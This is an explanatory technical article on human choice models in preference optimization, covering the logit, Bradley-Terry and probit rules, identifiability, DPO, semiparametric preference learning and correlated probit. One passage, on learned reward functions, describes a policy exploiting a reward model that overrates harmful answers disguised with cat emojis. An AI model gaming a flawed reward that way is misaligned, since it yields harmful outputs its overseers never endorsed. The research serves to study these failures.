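# Alternatives to the Boltzmann (Logit) Model of Human Choice in Preference Optimization

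## How the logit rule turns human choices into rewards

Preference optimization trains AI systems on human judgements about which of two outputs is better. It suits goals that are hard to define with a formula, such as a helpful answer or a well-executed backflip, because most people can still look at two attempts and pick the better one. A program uses many such choices to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to each output, and the system then learns to produce outputs with high numbers. When the fitting and the learning are separate steps, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

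Inferring rewards from people's choices requires an assumption about how people choose. The same person may choose differently on different days, so the program needs a choice model, which is a formula for the probability that someone picks A over B, given the rewards of A and B. Most systems use the logit choice rule. For pairs of options, it is the same as the Bradley-Terry model from statistics, and researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning call it Boltzmann rationality. People depart from this rule in ways that psychologists know well, and the natural response is to replace it with a more realistic model. Such a model might yield a better reward, or it might just add parameters that the data cannot determine.

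### From comparisons to a reward

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors compared pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five. Contractors could also declare a tie, which counted half for each clip, or say that they could not compare the two, which removed the pair from the data. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and a clip's reward was the sum over its moments. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

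To link rewards to picks, they used the logit rule. With its usual extra parameter it reads:

P(A over B) = σ(β · [r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly a difference in reward affects the choice. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the one with the higher reward approaches 1. Most implementations fix β at 1 and leave it out of the formula. The Elo rating system in chess uses a similar rule. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other, much as a difference in reward predicts how often people prefer one clip to another.

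Fitting then means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded choices likely. The program minimizes

loss = − average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all comparisons. If the current reward function puts the chosen option 2 points ahead, the pair costs 0.13. If it puts the chosen option 2 points behind, the pair costs 2.13, and the fitting procedure adjusts the network to close the gap. For language models the network is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score for a whole response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the Bradley-Terry version the canonical reward model and attributes to it the majority of preference tuning for language models and other AI systems.

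Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the logit rule and drops the separate reward model. In ordinary RLHF the language model, or policy, learns to earn reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from a frozen earlier version of itself, the reference model. The penalty is a weight κ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known exact solution to this trade-off: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/κ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solved for r, this makes the reward of a response equal to κ times the logarithm of (policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The logit rule uses only differences, so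 the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

DPO loss = − average of log σ(κ · [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference model, all for a given prompt. Each log-ratio is the implied reward of a response. Training raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the implied rewards currently put in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues write β for the penalty weight. The separate letter κ matters because the two quantities have different origins, one in the training objective and the other in the people who gave the labels.

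### Where the rule comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 from the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that the odds between two options should not depend on what other options are available. Economists, including Daniel McFadden, derived it from random utility models, in which each option has a true value plus random noise and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. The rule can also be derived by giving the chooser a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading choices over several options. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses random utility for the person who compares responses and a KL penalty, which is closely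 related to the entropy bonus, for the policy being trained.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives the fullest axiomatic treatment of the logit rule. It assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives and that better options are more likely to be chosen, and applies both assumptions to an agent's choices and to the value the agent places on a menu. It proves that these assumptions, together with standard axioms of expected utility, imply the logit form and the entropy bonus. The result gives limited support for using the rule in reward learning, because Pitis proposes the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose and does not claim that people choose that way. The proof also needs at least three options, while engineers mostly apply the rule to preference data, which usually has two. With two options, any increasing function of the reward difference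 satisfies the independence axiom, so the axioms do not determine the rule's exact shape, and the case for the logit form rests on convenience and fit.

### What the choices leave open

If response A's reward is 1 point higher than response B's, the logit rule predicts that people choose A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 2. Keeping β at 1 and doubling every reward widens the gap to 2 points and also gives 88%. Doubling β and doubling the rewards have the same effect on every pair because the formula depends only on their product. Collecting more comparisons would therefore estimate the 88% more precisely, but would not distinguish a reliable judge with mild preferences from an erratic judge with strong ones.

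A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would reveal its value. Choices alone identify only the product of the rationality parameter β and the scale of the reward, not either one separately. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), experimenters who estimate β use calibration questions for which they already know the reward, but no such questions exist for most real tasks.

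The zero point of the reward is also arbitrary. Adding 5 points to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences the same, so no predicted choice changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized their rewards to a mean of zero. Zeng and colleagues note that, in a version of the rule with β set to 1, fixing the reward of one reference option makes the best-fitting reward unique.

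Much of this freedom is harmless. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) counts the true reward as identifiable if unlimited data reveal any reward that leads to the same behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues proved that shifting all rewards for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the best policy. Scale matters only relative to the penalty. If people choose with rationality parameter β, the DPO loss multiplies the bracket by β times κ, so assuming β = 2 instead of β = 1 and halving κ gives the same loss. Pitis concludes that tuning reward scale and penalty weight separately is redundant.

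A single β for all comparisons does little more than set the units of reward, but ignoring variation in β can distort the inferred rewards. If labellers judge code with β = 2 and poems with β = 1, and the better response leads by 1 point in both cases, they pick the better code 88% of the time and the better poem 73% of the time. Fitting these choices with β = 1 throughout gives a lead of 2 points for code and 1 point for poems. Labellers' choices cannot reveal this mistake because they compare responses to the same prompt, never a program with a poem. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary between comparisons according to how reliable the feedback is likely to be. The estimate of reliability must therefore draw on information besides the choices.

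A choice model can also be misspecified, meaning that it differs from the process that produced the choices. Unlike a lack of identifiability, this can be detectable from the data. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the logit rule was misspecified because it implies that mistakes die out as the gap in reward grows, whereas real people occasionally make mistakes even on easy questions. They therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. Suppose this is true, and responses A, B and C are each 3 points ahead of the next. People then choose A over B 91% of the time, B over C 91% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time. A plain logit model fitted to each pair separately gives leads of 2.3, 2.3 and 2.9 points. But the first two leads add up to 4.6, so no set of three rewards can reproduce all three percentages under the logit rule. With enough data, a researcher could notice the poor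 fit. If people compared only A and B, the logit model would fit perfectly and the data would not reveal the error.

### What a rival model can change

Three parts of the logit account can be replaced. The first is the noise, which can follow another distribution, such as the Gaussian in Thurstone's probit model. For choices between two options, this changes the link function, the increasing curve that turns a reward difference into a probability. The second is how people value outcomes. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, for example, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The third is the assumption that people plan perfectly, which matters when the evidence is a person's behaviour over many steps and that person looks only a few steps ahead.

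### Three meanings of "better"

When researchers report that one of these replacements beats the logit rule, they may mean any of three things.

The prediction test checks whether the model predicts choices that were not used to fit it. It requires only a dataset. The recovery test checks whether the fitted reward matches the true one, apart from the shift and scale, which choices don't determine. The true reward must be known, so in practice the people are replaced with a synthetic teacher, a program that labels comparisons using a known reward and a known choice model. The policy test checks whether a system trained on the fitted reward behaves better, as measured by the known reward if there is one and otherwise by human or automated judges.

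In the code and poems example above, the program that assumes β = 1 passes the prediction test because it predicts both percentages exactly, but it fails the recovery test because it overstates the lead for code by a factor of two. The error does less harm on the policy test, since the better response still ranks first for every prompt, though training pushes too hard on code relative to poems.

A reward model that ranks responses more accurately can also lead to a worse policy. Suppose a language model writes response A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%, the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and the penalty weight κ is 0.1. A reward model that assigns 0.02, 0 and −1 ranks every pair correctly. But it barely separates A from B, the two responses the language model almost always produces, so the best policy under it writes A only 55% of the time. Another reward model assigns 1, 0 and 0.5, which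 puts B and C in the wrong order, but the best policy under it writes A more than 99.9% of the time.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when reward variance is low, meaning that rewards differ little across the responses the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly while a very inaccurate one trains it fast. The proof of this comparison covers only a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some runs, a proxy reward worked better than the true reward.

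Accuracy is a crude version of the prediction test because it measures which response scores higher but not by how much. A test on probabilities would have revealed the error in the first reward model in the example, which predicts that people choose A over B 50.5% of the time, while the logit rule with the true rewards and β = 1 gives 73%. Probabilities are also more informative for comparing choice models, since the logit and probit rules predict the same favourite when given the same rewards.

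A reward model that predicts held-out choices well can still produce a poor policy, because training moves the policy towards responses that the data hardly covered. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a small enough expected error in the reward model guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions under which the policy can be far worse than the best one. Lukas's blog summary of the work, *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space almost never occur in the training data, so a reward model can overrate them with almost no increase in its measured error, and the policy may then find them. These are worst cases, and Lukas expects neural networks to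 do better in many settings. A choice model that fits people more closely would not remove the problem, because the error is in responses that nobody compared.

Conversely, the policy test can miss real differences between reward models. In experiments from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that scores reward models by accuracy, models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similarly good policies after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A mismatch between the policy and the language model from which the reward model was trained hurt results far more than a lower score did, and in those cases the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. A tie between two choice models on the policy test is therefore weak evidence that they recovered the same reward, and a win may be due more to training details such as this mismatch than to a more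 accurate account of how people choose.

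## Theory and tests of the noise: probit, logit and unknown links

Thurstone's probit model differs from the logit model only in its noise. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published it in 1927 to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes. He assumed that the same object makes a slightly different impression on a person each time, and that these impressions follow a bell curve.

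### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

Suppose the momentary impression of response A is its reward r(A) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s_A, and likewise for B. A person picks A whenever A makes the stronger impression, so the choice depends on the difference between the two impressions. That difference is again Gaussian. Its mean is r(A) − r(B), and its variance is s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B, where ρ is the correlation between the two noise terms. The probability that the difference is above zero gives Thurstone's law:

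P(A over B) = Φ( [r(A) − r(B)] / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B) )

Here Φ(x), the cumulative normal curve, is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Thurstone used the law in reverse, to infer the gap between two items from the share of judgements favouring one of them. If 84% of judgements favour A over B, A leads by one standard deviation of the difference, because 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean.

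In this general form the law has more unknowns than data. Ten responses make 45 pairs and so yield 45 percentages, but there are also 45 correlations, on top of ten rewards and ten standard deviations. Thurstone therefore worked through a series of simplifications. The last of them, Case V, assumes equal standard deviations and no correlation. The denominator is then the same for every pair, and with a suitable unit of reward it equals 1:

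P(A over B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B))

Machine-learning papers that mention the Thurstone or probit model usually mean Case V. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) states a more general version, with a separate variance for each response but no correlation, and then replaces the Gaussian with a distribution that a neural network learns. With separate variances, the same difference in score can give different choice probabilities, so no single link function can fit them all. If A and B both have noise of standard deviation 1 and A scores 1 point higher, people choose A 76% of the time. If A also scores 1 point higher than C, but C's noise has standard deviation 3, they choose A over C only 62% of the time. Correlated noise adds a further problem that pairwise choices cannot resolve.

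### Gumbel noise and Yellott's theorem

With Gumbel noise, the same derivation gives the logit rule, because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same spread follows the logistic distribution. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that assuming independent logistic noise for each comparison leads to a contradiction. The noise in A versus C is the sum of the noise in A versus B and in B versus C, but the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Gumbel noise on each response avoids this because both of those comparisons include B's noise, so their noise terms are not independent.

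In 1977 the psychologist John Yellott proved a converse. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, and choices from pairs and from larger sets all obey Luce's rule, then the noise must be Gumbel. The theorem fails for pairs alone, because the difference between two independent noise terms can be logistic even when the terms are not Gumbel. Pairwise preference data could therefore confirm the logistic curve to any precision without showing that the noise is Gumbel.

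Yellott also derived Gumbel noise from a condition about duplicates. Someone who picks tea over coffee 60% of the time, when offered one cup of each, should still pick tea 60% of the time from a tray with ten cups of each. This holds exactly with Gumbel noise, because the best of ten cups again has a Gumbel distribution, shifted upwards by log 10 for both drinks. With Gaussian noise, the best of many cups varies less and less as the tray grows, so tea's small lead matters more and its share climbs towards 100%. The two kinds of noise give nearly the same predictions for pairs but can give quite different ones for large sets.

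### How far apart the two curves are

The logistic curve with slope 1.702, σ(1.702·z), stays within 0.01 of the normal curve Φ(z) everywhere, so telling the logit and probit models apart takes a lot of data. Suppose people choose A over B 84.1% of the time and B over C 84.1% of the time. The probit model then predicts that they choose A over C 97.7% of the time, and the logit model predicts 96.6%. Even if the first two percentages were known exactly, the gap between these predictions would reach two standard errors only after about 800 judgements of A against C.

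Leaderboards can supply that many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of competing language models, which has 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons. In reward-model data, by contrast, each response typically appears in just one comparison, and the network has to generalize from the response's text.

The relative difference between the curves is largest in the tails. The table shows what happens when a labeller picks the response that the model ranks lower by one to four standard deviations. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the label.

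| Gap against the label | Probability, probit | Probability, logit | Loss, probit | Loss, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 1.84 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.78 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.60% | 6.61 | 5.11 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.11% | 10.36 | 6.81 |

When the reward gap is four standard deviations of the noise, a label favoring the lower-reward response has a probability of about 1 in 32,000 under the probit model and 1 in 900 under the logit model. The logit loss on such a label grows roughly linearly with the gap, and its gradient never exceeds 1.7 per standard deviation. The probit loss grows roughly with the square of the gap, and its gradient at four standard deviations is 4.2. A few careless labels can therefore distort a probit fit more than a logit fit.

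Allowing separately for careless answers removes most of this difference. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, so even the most surprising label has a probability of at least 5% and a loss of at most 3.0. The label in the last row then has a loss of 3.0 under either link. For mislabelled pairs, how a model treats lapses of attention therefore matters more than whether its noise is Gaussian or Gumbel.

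### When the shape of the link matters

If people have compared two responses directly and often enough, the choice of link does not affect which response gets the higher reward, because every increasing link that equals one half at zero gives it to the response that wins more than half the time.

Fitting the wrong link can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose choices follow the probit model, with A leading C by 1, C leading D by 1, and B leading D by 1.9, and labellers compare only these three pairs. A logit model can match all three choice percentages exactly, with leads of 1.67, 1.67 and 3.52. It then places A 3.34 above D and B 3.52 above D, so it ranks B over A, although A's true reward is higher. When two links are as similar as probit and logit, only near ties can be reversed. In this example, the reversal happens only if B's true lead over D is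 between 1.82 and 2.

The size of the rewards can matter too. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so only the ranking counts. In training with a divergence penalty, the distances between rewards also count, but the choice between probit and logit has only a small effect. Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, κ is 1, and A leads B by 1 and C by 3 under the probit model. The best policy writes A 71% of the time. A logit model fitted to the comparisons of A with B and A with C, and rescaled to agree about A and B, puts C 3.96 points below A, which raises that share to 72%.

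### Ranking as the goal

Sun and colleagues took the ranking argument furthest. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two responses as the true reward does. They argue that order consistency is sufficient because increasing transformations of the reward do not affect a system that only searches for the best response. They assume only that labellers are more likely to choose the correct label when the reward gap is larger, which is true in both the logit and probit models.

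They prove that a model which agrees closely enough with noisy labels must also agree with the true order, but the conditions are strict. For one choice of the theorem's constants, the model must agree with 99.5% of the labels, and labellers must be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. Even then, the theorem guarantees the correct order for only about 70% of pairs. Real labellers err far more than 3% of the time, so the practical case for order consistency rests on experiments.

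The alternative they tested labels each response separately as "won" or "lost" and trains an ordinary classifier to predict that label, instead of modeling the comparison between responses. The classifier's score serves as the reward, and in effect it estimates how often a response beats a random opponent.

The 2024 experiments used three small models of that time (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations. Prompts came from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model served as the true reward, and a synthetic teacher labelled between 5,000 and 40,000 pairs with the logit rule. Sun and colleagues varied β from 0.5 to 10, which gave error rates from 38% down to 5%. To evaluate each learned reward, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses and scored that response with the true reward. The study comprised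 more than 12,000 runs.

The classifiers generally outperformed the Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as the labels got worse. The teacher followed the logit rule, so the Bradley-Terry models often did worse despite having the correct link. The gap must come from how well each method learns from limited and noisy data, so it is not evidence that people depart from the logit rule. Best-of-500 sampling ignores the distances between rewards, so the study does not show how the classifiers would perform in training with a divergence penalty.

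Comparing responses to different prompts also helped, especially when responses to the same prompt were too similar to tell apart. Such comparisons produce larger reward gaps, so the labels are more accurate.

Direct tests of probit against logit in reward modelling are hard to find. Sun and colleagues derive the probit version but trained only a Bradley-Terry network and two kinds of classifier. They say game ratings favour the logistic curve because it fits the data better and is convenient. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the Thurstone model as a variant that differs only in its noise distribution. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) describes both models as accurate and easy to use when options are close in value. Because the two curves are so similar, a test on ordinary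 preference data would probably show no clear difference, unless mislabelled pairs made one model perform better.

### Learning a policy without knowing the link

Human choices may follow a curve that differs from the logistic much more than the probit does. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) asks whether a policy can be learned from preferences when the link is unknown. The method assumes that each response has a true reward and that people are more likely to prefer a response the more its reward exceeds the other's, but it does not assume a shape for the curve. Economists have studied such semiparametric models since the 1970s, mostly to estimate a few coefficients, whereas Kallus aims to find the best policy.

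The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average divergence from the reference model stays within a fixed limit. When the divergence is KL, this policy has the same exponential form as in DPO, with the penalty weight κ* set so that the divergence equals the limit. The difference in reward between A and B is then κ*·t, where t is the difference between their implied rewards under the best policy. If people choose A with probability F(r(A) − r(B)) for some unknown increasing link F, that probability equals F(κ*·t), which is also an unknown increasing function of t.

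Statisticians call this a single-index model because the two long texts affect the choice only through one number, t. To use it, Kallus assumes that the policy class is realizable, meaning that some setting of the network's parameters produces the best policy. The policy can then be trained so that its differences in implied reward, passed through some increasing curve, fit the labels.

A free curve cannot absorb every error in t, because differences in implied reward add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. If another policy fits the labels equally well but turns each difference t into m(t), its differences must also add up. So m(1) + m(1) = m(2), and the same must hold for all other combinations of differences. The only increasing functions with this property are straight lines through zero. The data therefore determine the implied rewards up to a single scale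 factor, given at least three possible responses per prompt and sufficiently varied comparisons.

The divergence budget determines the scale of the implied rewards, because multiplying them all by a larger constant moves the policy further from the reference model, and only one constant makes the average divergence equal the budget. In practice, one adjusts this constant after training, using a set of prompts and no further labels. If the engineer fixed the penalty weight instead of the budget, the right policy would depend on the scale of the true reward, which one cannot infer from the choices.

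These results all assume that the same curve applies to every pair. The assumption fails if labellers judge code with β = 2 and poems with β = 1, or if responses have different amounts of Thurstone noise. If the noise can vary freely from pair to pair, subject only to having a median of zero, we can learn little more from the labels than which response is better. The guarantees also fail when the policy class does not contain the best policy. Each learning method then tends toward the policy that fits best by its own criterion, which may not be the one closest to the best policy.

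### Three learners and two experiments

Kallus develops three ways to fit the model. Profiled SPO (PSPO) re-estimates the curve for each candidate policy. It sorts the pairs by t, fits the increasing step curve that best matches the labels, and scores the policy by how likely the labels are under that curve. With unlimited data it finds the right policy, but small changes in the policy can make the fitted curve jump, which makes the objective less smooth and harder to optimize.

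Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) replaces the step curve with a smooth local average of the labels around each value of t. Its objective is designed so that a small error in the estimated curve has only a second-order effect on the policy. The smooth curve may slope downwards, so a policy with every preference reversed would fit just as well. OSPO therefore checks afterwards whether t correlates positively with the labels and flips the sign if it doesn't.

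Ranking SPO (RSPO) compares pairs with each other instead of estimating a curve. It trains the policy to give a higher t to pairs in which the first response won than to pairs in which it lost. The version used in the experiments is a small change to DPO. If m_i is the winner's implied reward minus the loser's in pair i under the policy, DPO minimizes the average of −log σ(m_i), while this version minimizes the average of −log σ(m_i + m_j) over all combinations of two pairs.

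Kallus proves no rate of convergence for PSPO, and the guarantees for RSPO can be much weaker than those for OSPO. In one worked case, the error bound shrinks with the number of comparisons n as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with RSPO. The RSPO bound also applies to an exact ranking objective, which gradient methods cannot optimize directly, not to the logistic version used in practice.

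Both experiments used a synthetic teacher whose link Kallus could bend:

P(A over B) = ½·σ(4(u − s)) + ½·σ(4(u + s))

Here u is A's lead in reward and s controls the distortion. At s = 0 the link is logistic. At s = 1.5 it is as if half the judgements gave A a bonus of 1.5 points and half gave B the same bonus. A lead of 1 point wins only 56% of the time, while a lead of 2 points wins 94% of the time. Fitting a logit model to these percentages gives a second lead more than eleven times the first, when it is only twice as large. A policy trained with a divergence penalty would inherit that error.

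Kallus ran the first experiment 1,000 times, each with 10 possible actions, 1,000 comparisons and a small neural network as the policy. With a logistic link, all the methods performed well. As s grew, DPO got steadily worse. RSPO held up under mild distortion but then declined too, which Kallus attributes to the logistic function in its loss. OSPO earned the most reward throughout, while PSPO earned less but stayed nearly level.

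The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with two responses to each. A larger reward model supplied the true rewards, and the bent link turned them into labels. The methods again performed similarly under a logistic link, and DPO again fell behind as the distortion grew. The order among the new methods changed, with PSPO and OSPO noisy and RSPO the most stable. Kallus ran only four repetitions and advises reading the results qualitatively.

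These results show that a badly wrong link can harm DPO and that other methods can limit the damage. They don't show how wrong the logistic link is for people, because the distortion was artificial. If human choices followed the probit model, the logistic curve would already be almost right, and the extra noise from estimating a link could easily outweigh the benefit.

### Other ways to avoid a fixed link

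Estimating the curve also helps in sports ratings, where each competitor has many recorded results. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) alternates between fitting the competitors' scores to the current curve and fitting the best increasing curve to the current scores. On synthetic data with a heavy-tailed link, and on one season each of Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis, the method ranked competitors better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in most settings and often predicted unseen match-ups better too.

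With few matches, the ordinary model overfits, so flattening the curve helps even when the logistic link is correct. Only the gains with many competitors or many matches suggest that the link is wrong. Repeating the alternation too often made predictions worse, and re-estimating the curve once was usually best. The fitted curve can also give an outcome a probability of exactly 0, which makes the logarithmic loss infinite if that outcome occurs. Yamasaki's main experiments avoid this problem by using squared error.

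A more radical option is to use only the direction of each preference. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and has the old and new policies both attempt the task. It then collects one or more comparisons of their attempts and takes a majority vote. If the new policy wins, the parameters move in the direction of the change, and if it loses, they move the opposite way. The method works with any increasing link that is symmetric around one half, smooth, and not flat at zero. Its drawbacks are that it never estimates the size of the improvement and constantly needs new comparisons.

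Zhang and Ying tested it on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with teachers that used either a logistic or a linear link. They compared it mainly with ZPG, their 2024 algorithm, which converts votes into estimated differences in value by assuming a logistic link. The table gives the average return of the final policies over 50 runs. The evolution strategy in the last row keeps whichever variant of the policy the teacher prefers and assumes no link.

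| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

ZPG was slightly ahead when its assumed link was right and clearly behind when it was wrong. Zhang and Ying attribute the drop to the mismatch. However, the evolution strategy (last row) lost more than 400 points on Hopper, yet a wrong link cannot affect it. The new teacher's answers evidently also differed in how informative they were. That difference may explain some of ZPG's decline, although Sign-SZPO lost only about 50 points on each robot.

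In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask how closely a DPO-style loss depends on a choice model. They start from axioms that are weaker than Luce's and allow people to decline to choose. These axioms imply that the probability of choosing A over B is an increasing function of a difference in value, as in the logit and probit models, except that the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B may add up to less than 1.

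A proper loss is a penalty on predicted probabilities that is lowest, on average, when the forecaster states the true ones. Zhou and colleagues' main theorem is that for any increasing loss curve and any increasing choice curve, some proper loss connects the two. For example, DPO's loss is the logarithmic penalty applied to logit probabilities, but it is also some other proper penalty applied to probit probabilities. Zhou and colleagues conclude that designers can choose a loss without committing to a model of human choice, and that the loss need not be convex. Their only experiment, which they call a toy, compared three non-convex losses with an exponential one on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. An AI judge preferred the results of the non-convex losses 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of the time.

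The theorem does not imply that DPO recovers the right reward under every choice model. The proper loss it constructs may use a different penalty curve for each outcome of a comparison, whereas DPO uses the same curve whichever response wins. Under the probit model, people pick the better of two responses 84.1% of the time when its reward is 1 point higher and 97.7% of the time when it is 2 points higher. Given enough such data, DPO fits the logistic curve to those percentages and infers reward gaps of 1.67 and 3.76, a ratio of 2.25 instead of 2.

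## What pairwise comparisons cannot reveal about correlated preferences

The logit rule and Case V of Thurstone's model both treat the noise in one response as independent of the noise in every other. Real preferences often violate this assumption. Someone who likes one terse answer more than most people do will probably like other terse answers more too. Comparisons between two responses can fail to reveal such correlations, even when they considerably change the results of choices among three.

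### Red buses and blue buses

Under Luce's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), people who choose A twice as often as B when only those two are available must still do so when any third option C is added. The logit rule has this property because the odds of A against B are e^(β[r(A) − r(B)]), which does not involve C.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) credits the best-known counterexample to the economist Gerard Debreu, who reviewed Luce's book in 1960. Suppose half of all commuters prefer a red bus and half prefer a blue one. A second company then introduces another red bus, and commuters choosing between the two red buses are evenly split. The odds are now even for every pair of buses, so under IIA each bus gets a third of the passengers, and the red share rises from a half to two thirds. But people who prefer blue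 have no reason to switch, so the two red buses should split the half that the first one had.

### The correlated probit model

The correlated probit model allows utilities to be correlated across options. Each person draws a vector of utilities, one per option, from a multivariate normal distribution and picks the option with the highest utility. The mean vector μ contains the average utility of each option, and the covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each utility and the covariance of each pair. A covariance is positive if people who like one option more than average tend to like the other more than average too. The model extends Thurstone's general law from pairs to larger sets. For n options, the logit model has n parameters and the correlated probit has n(n+3)/2.

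Suppose the utilities of A, B and C have equal means and variances. With independent noise, people choosing among all three pick each one a third of the time. Now suppose A and B are almost perfectly correlated, while C stays independent. Each person values A and B almost equally, so C effectively faces a single competitor. People then choose C about half the time, and A and B about a quarter of the time each.

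Between these extremes, C's share rises steadily with the correlation between A and B. It is 38% at a correlation of 0.5 and 45% at 0.9, so an observer who knew that the means and variances were equal could infer the correlation from C's share. Pairwise choices would not help, however many were collected, because every pair splits 50/50 whatever the correlation. With about 35 choices among all three options, C's predicted shares under independent noise and near-perfect correlation would be two standard errors apart.

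### Why pairs are not enough

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that the problem also arises when the means are unequal. For any correlated probit model with three or more options, infinitely many other settings of μ and Σ give the same pairwise probabilities. By Thurstone's law, each pairwise probability depends only on the ratio of one option's lead in mean utility to the standard deviation of the utility difference. A lead of 2 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same probability as a lead of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Even after setting aside what no choice data could determine, three options leave four unknowns and only three pairwise probabilities.

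This affects the mean rewards as well as the correlations. Suppose people choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% and A over C 98%. These figures fit a model in which A's mean reward is 1 higher than B's, B's is 1 higher than C's, and every difference has standard deviation 1. They fit equally well if A's mean is 1 higher than B's and B's is 2 higher than C's, with standard deviations of 1 for A minus B, 2 for B minus C and 1.5 for A minus C. Pairwise data determine the order of the means, since the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, but they don't determine the relative sizes of the gaps, and a policy trained with a divergence penalty depends on those gaps.

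### How a third option helps

As with the logit rule, choices cannot determine the zero point or scale of the utilities, so Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fixed each person's average utility at zero and the total variance at n. They proved that, under these constraints, best-of-three choices and pairwise percentages together determine μ and Σ completely.

The proof first recovers the share of people with each ranking. People who prefer B to C either pick B from all three or have the ranking A, B, C. The share with that ranking is therefore the share who choose B over C minus the share who pick B from all three.

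For three options, the pairwise percentages give the ratio of each lead to its standard deviation. The ranking shares then give the correlations between the differences. For example, the more strongly A's lead over B correlates with A's lead over C, the more often A beats both. Because A minus C is the sum of A minus B and B minus C, the three standard deviations can be treated as the sides of a triangle whose angles depend on the correlations. The angles determine the relative sizes of the standard deviations, and multiplying each ratio by its relative standard deviation gives the leads up to a common scale. With more than three options, a pair's standard deviation must be the same in every triple that includes it, which puts all the standard deviations on one scale.

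In the 84% example, people offered all three options would pick C 1.3% of the time under the first model and 2.2% under the second. Three-way choices can therefore distinguish the two models, but it would take roughly a thousand of them.

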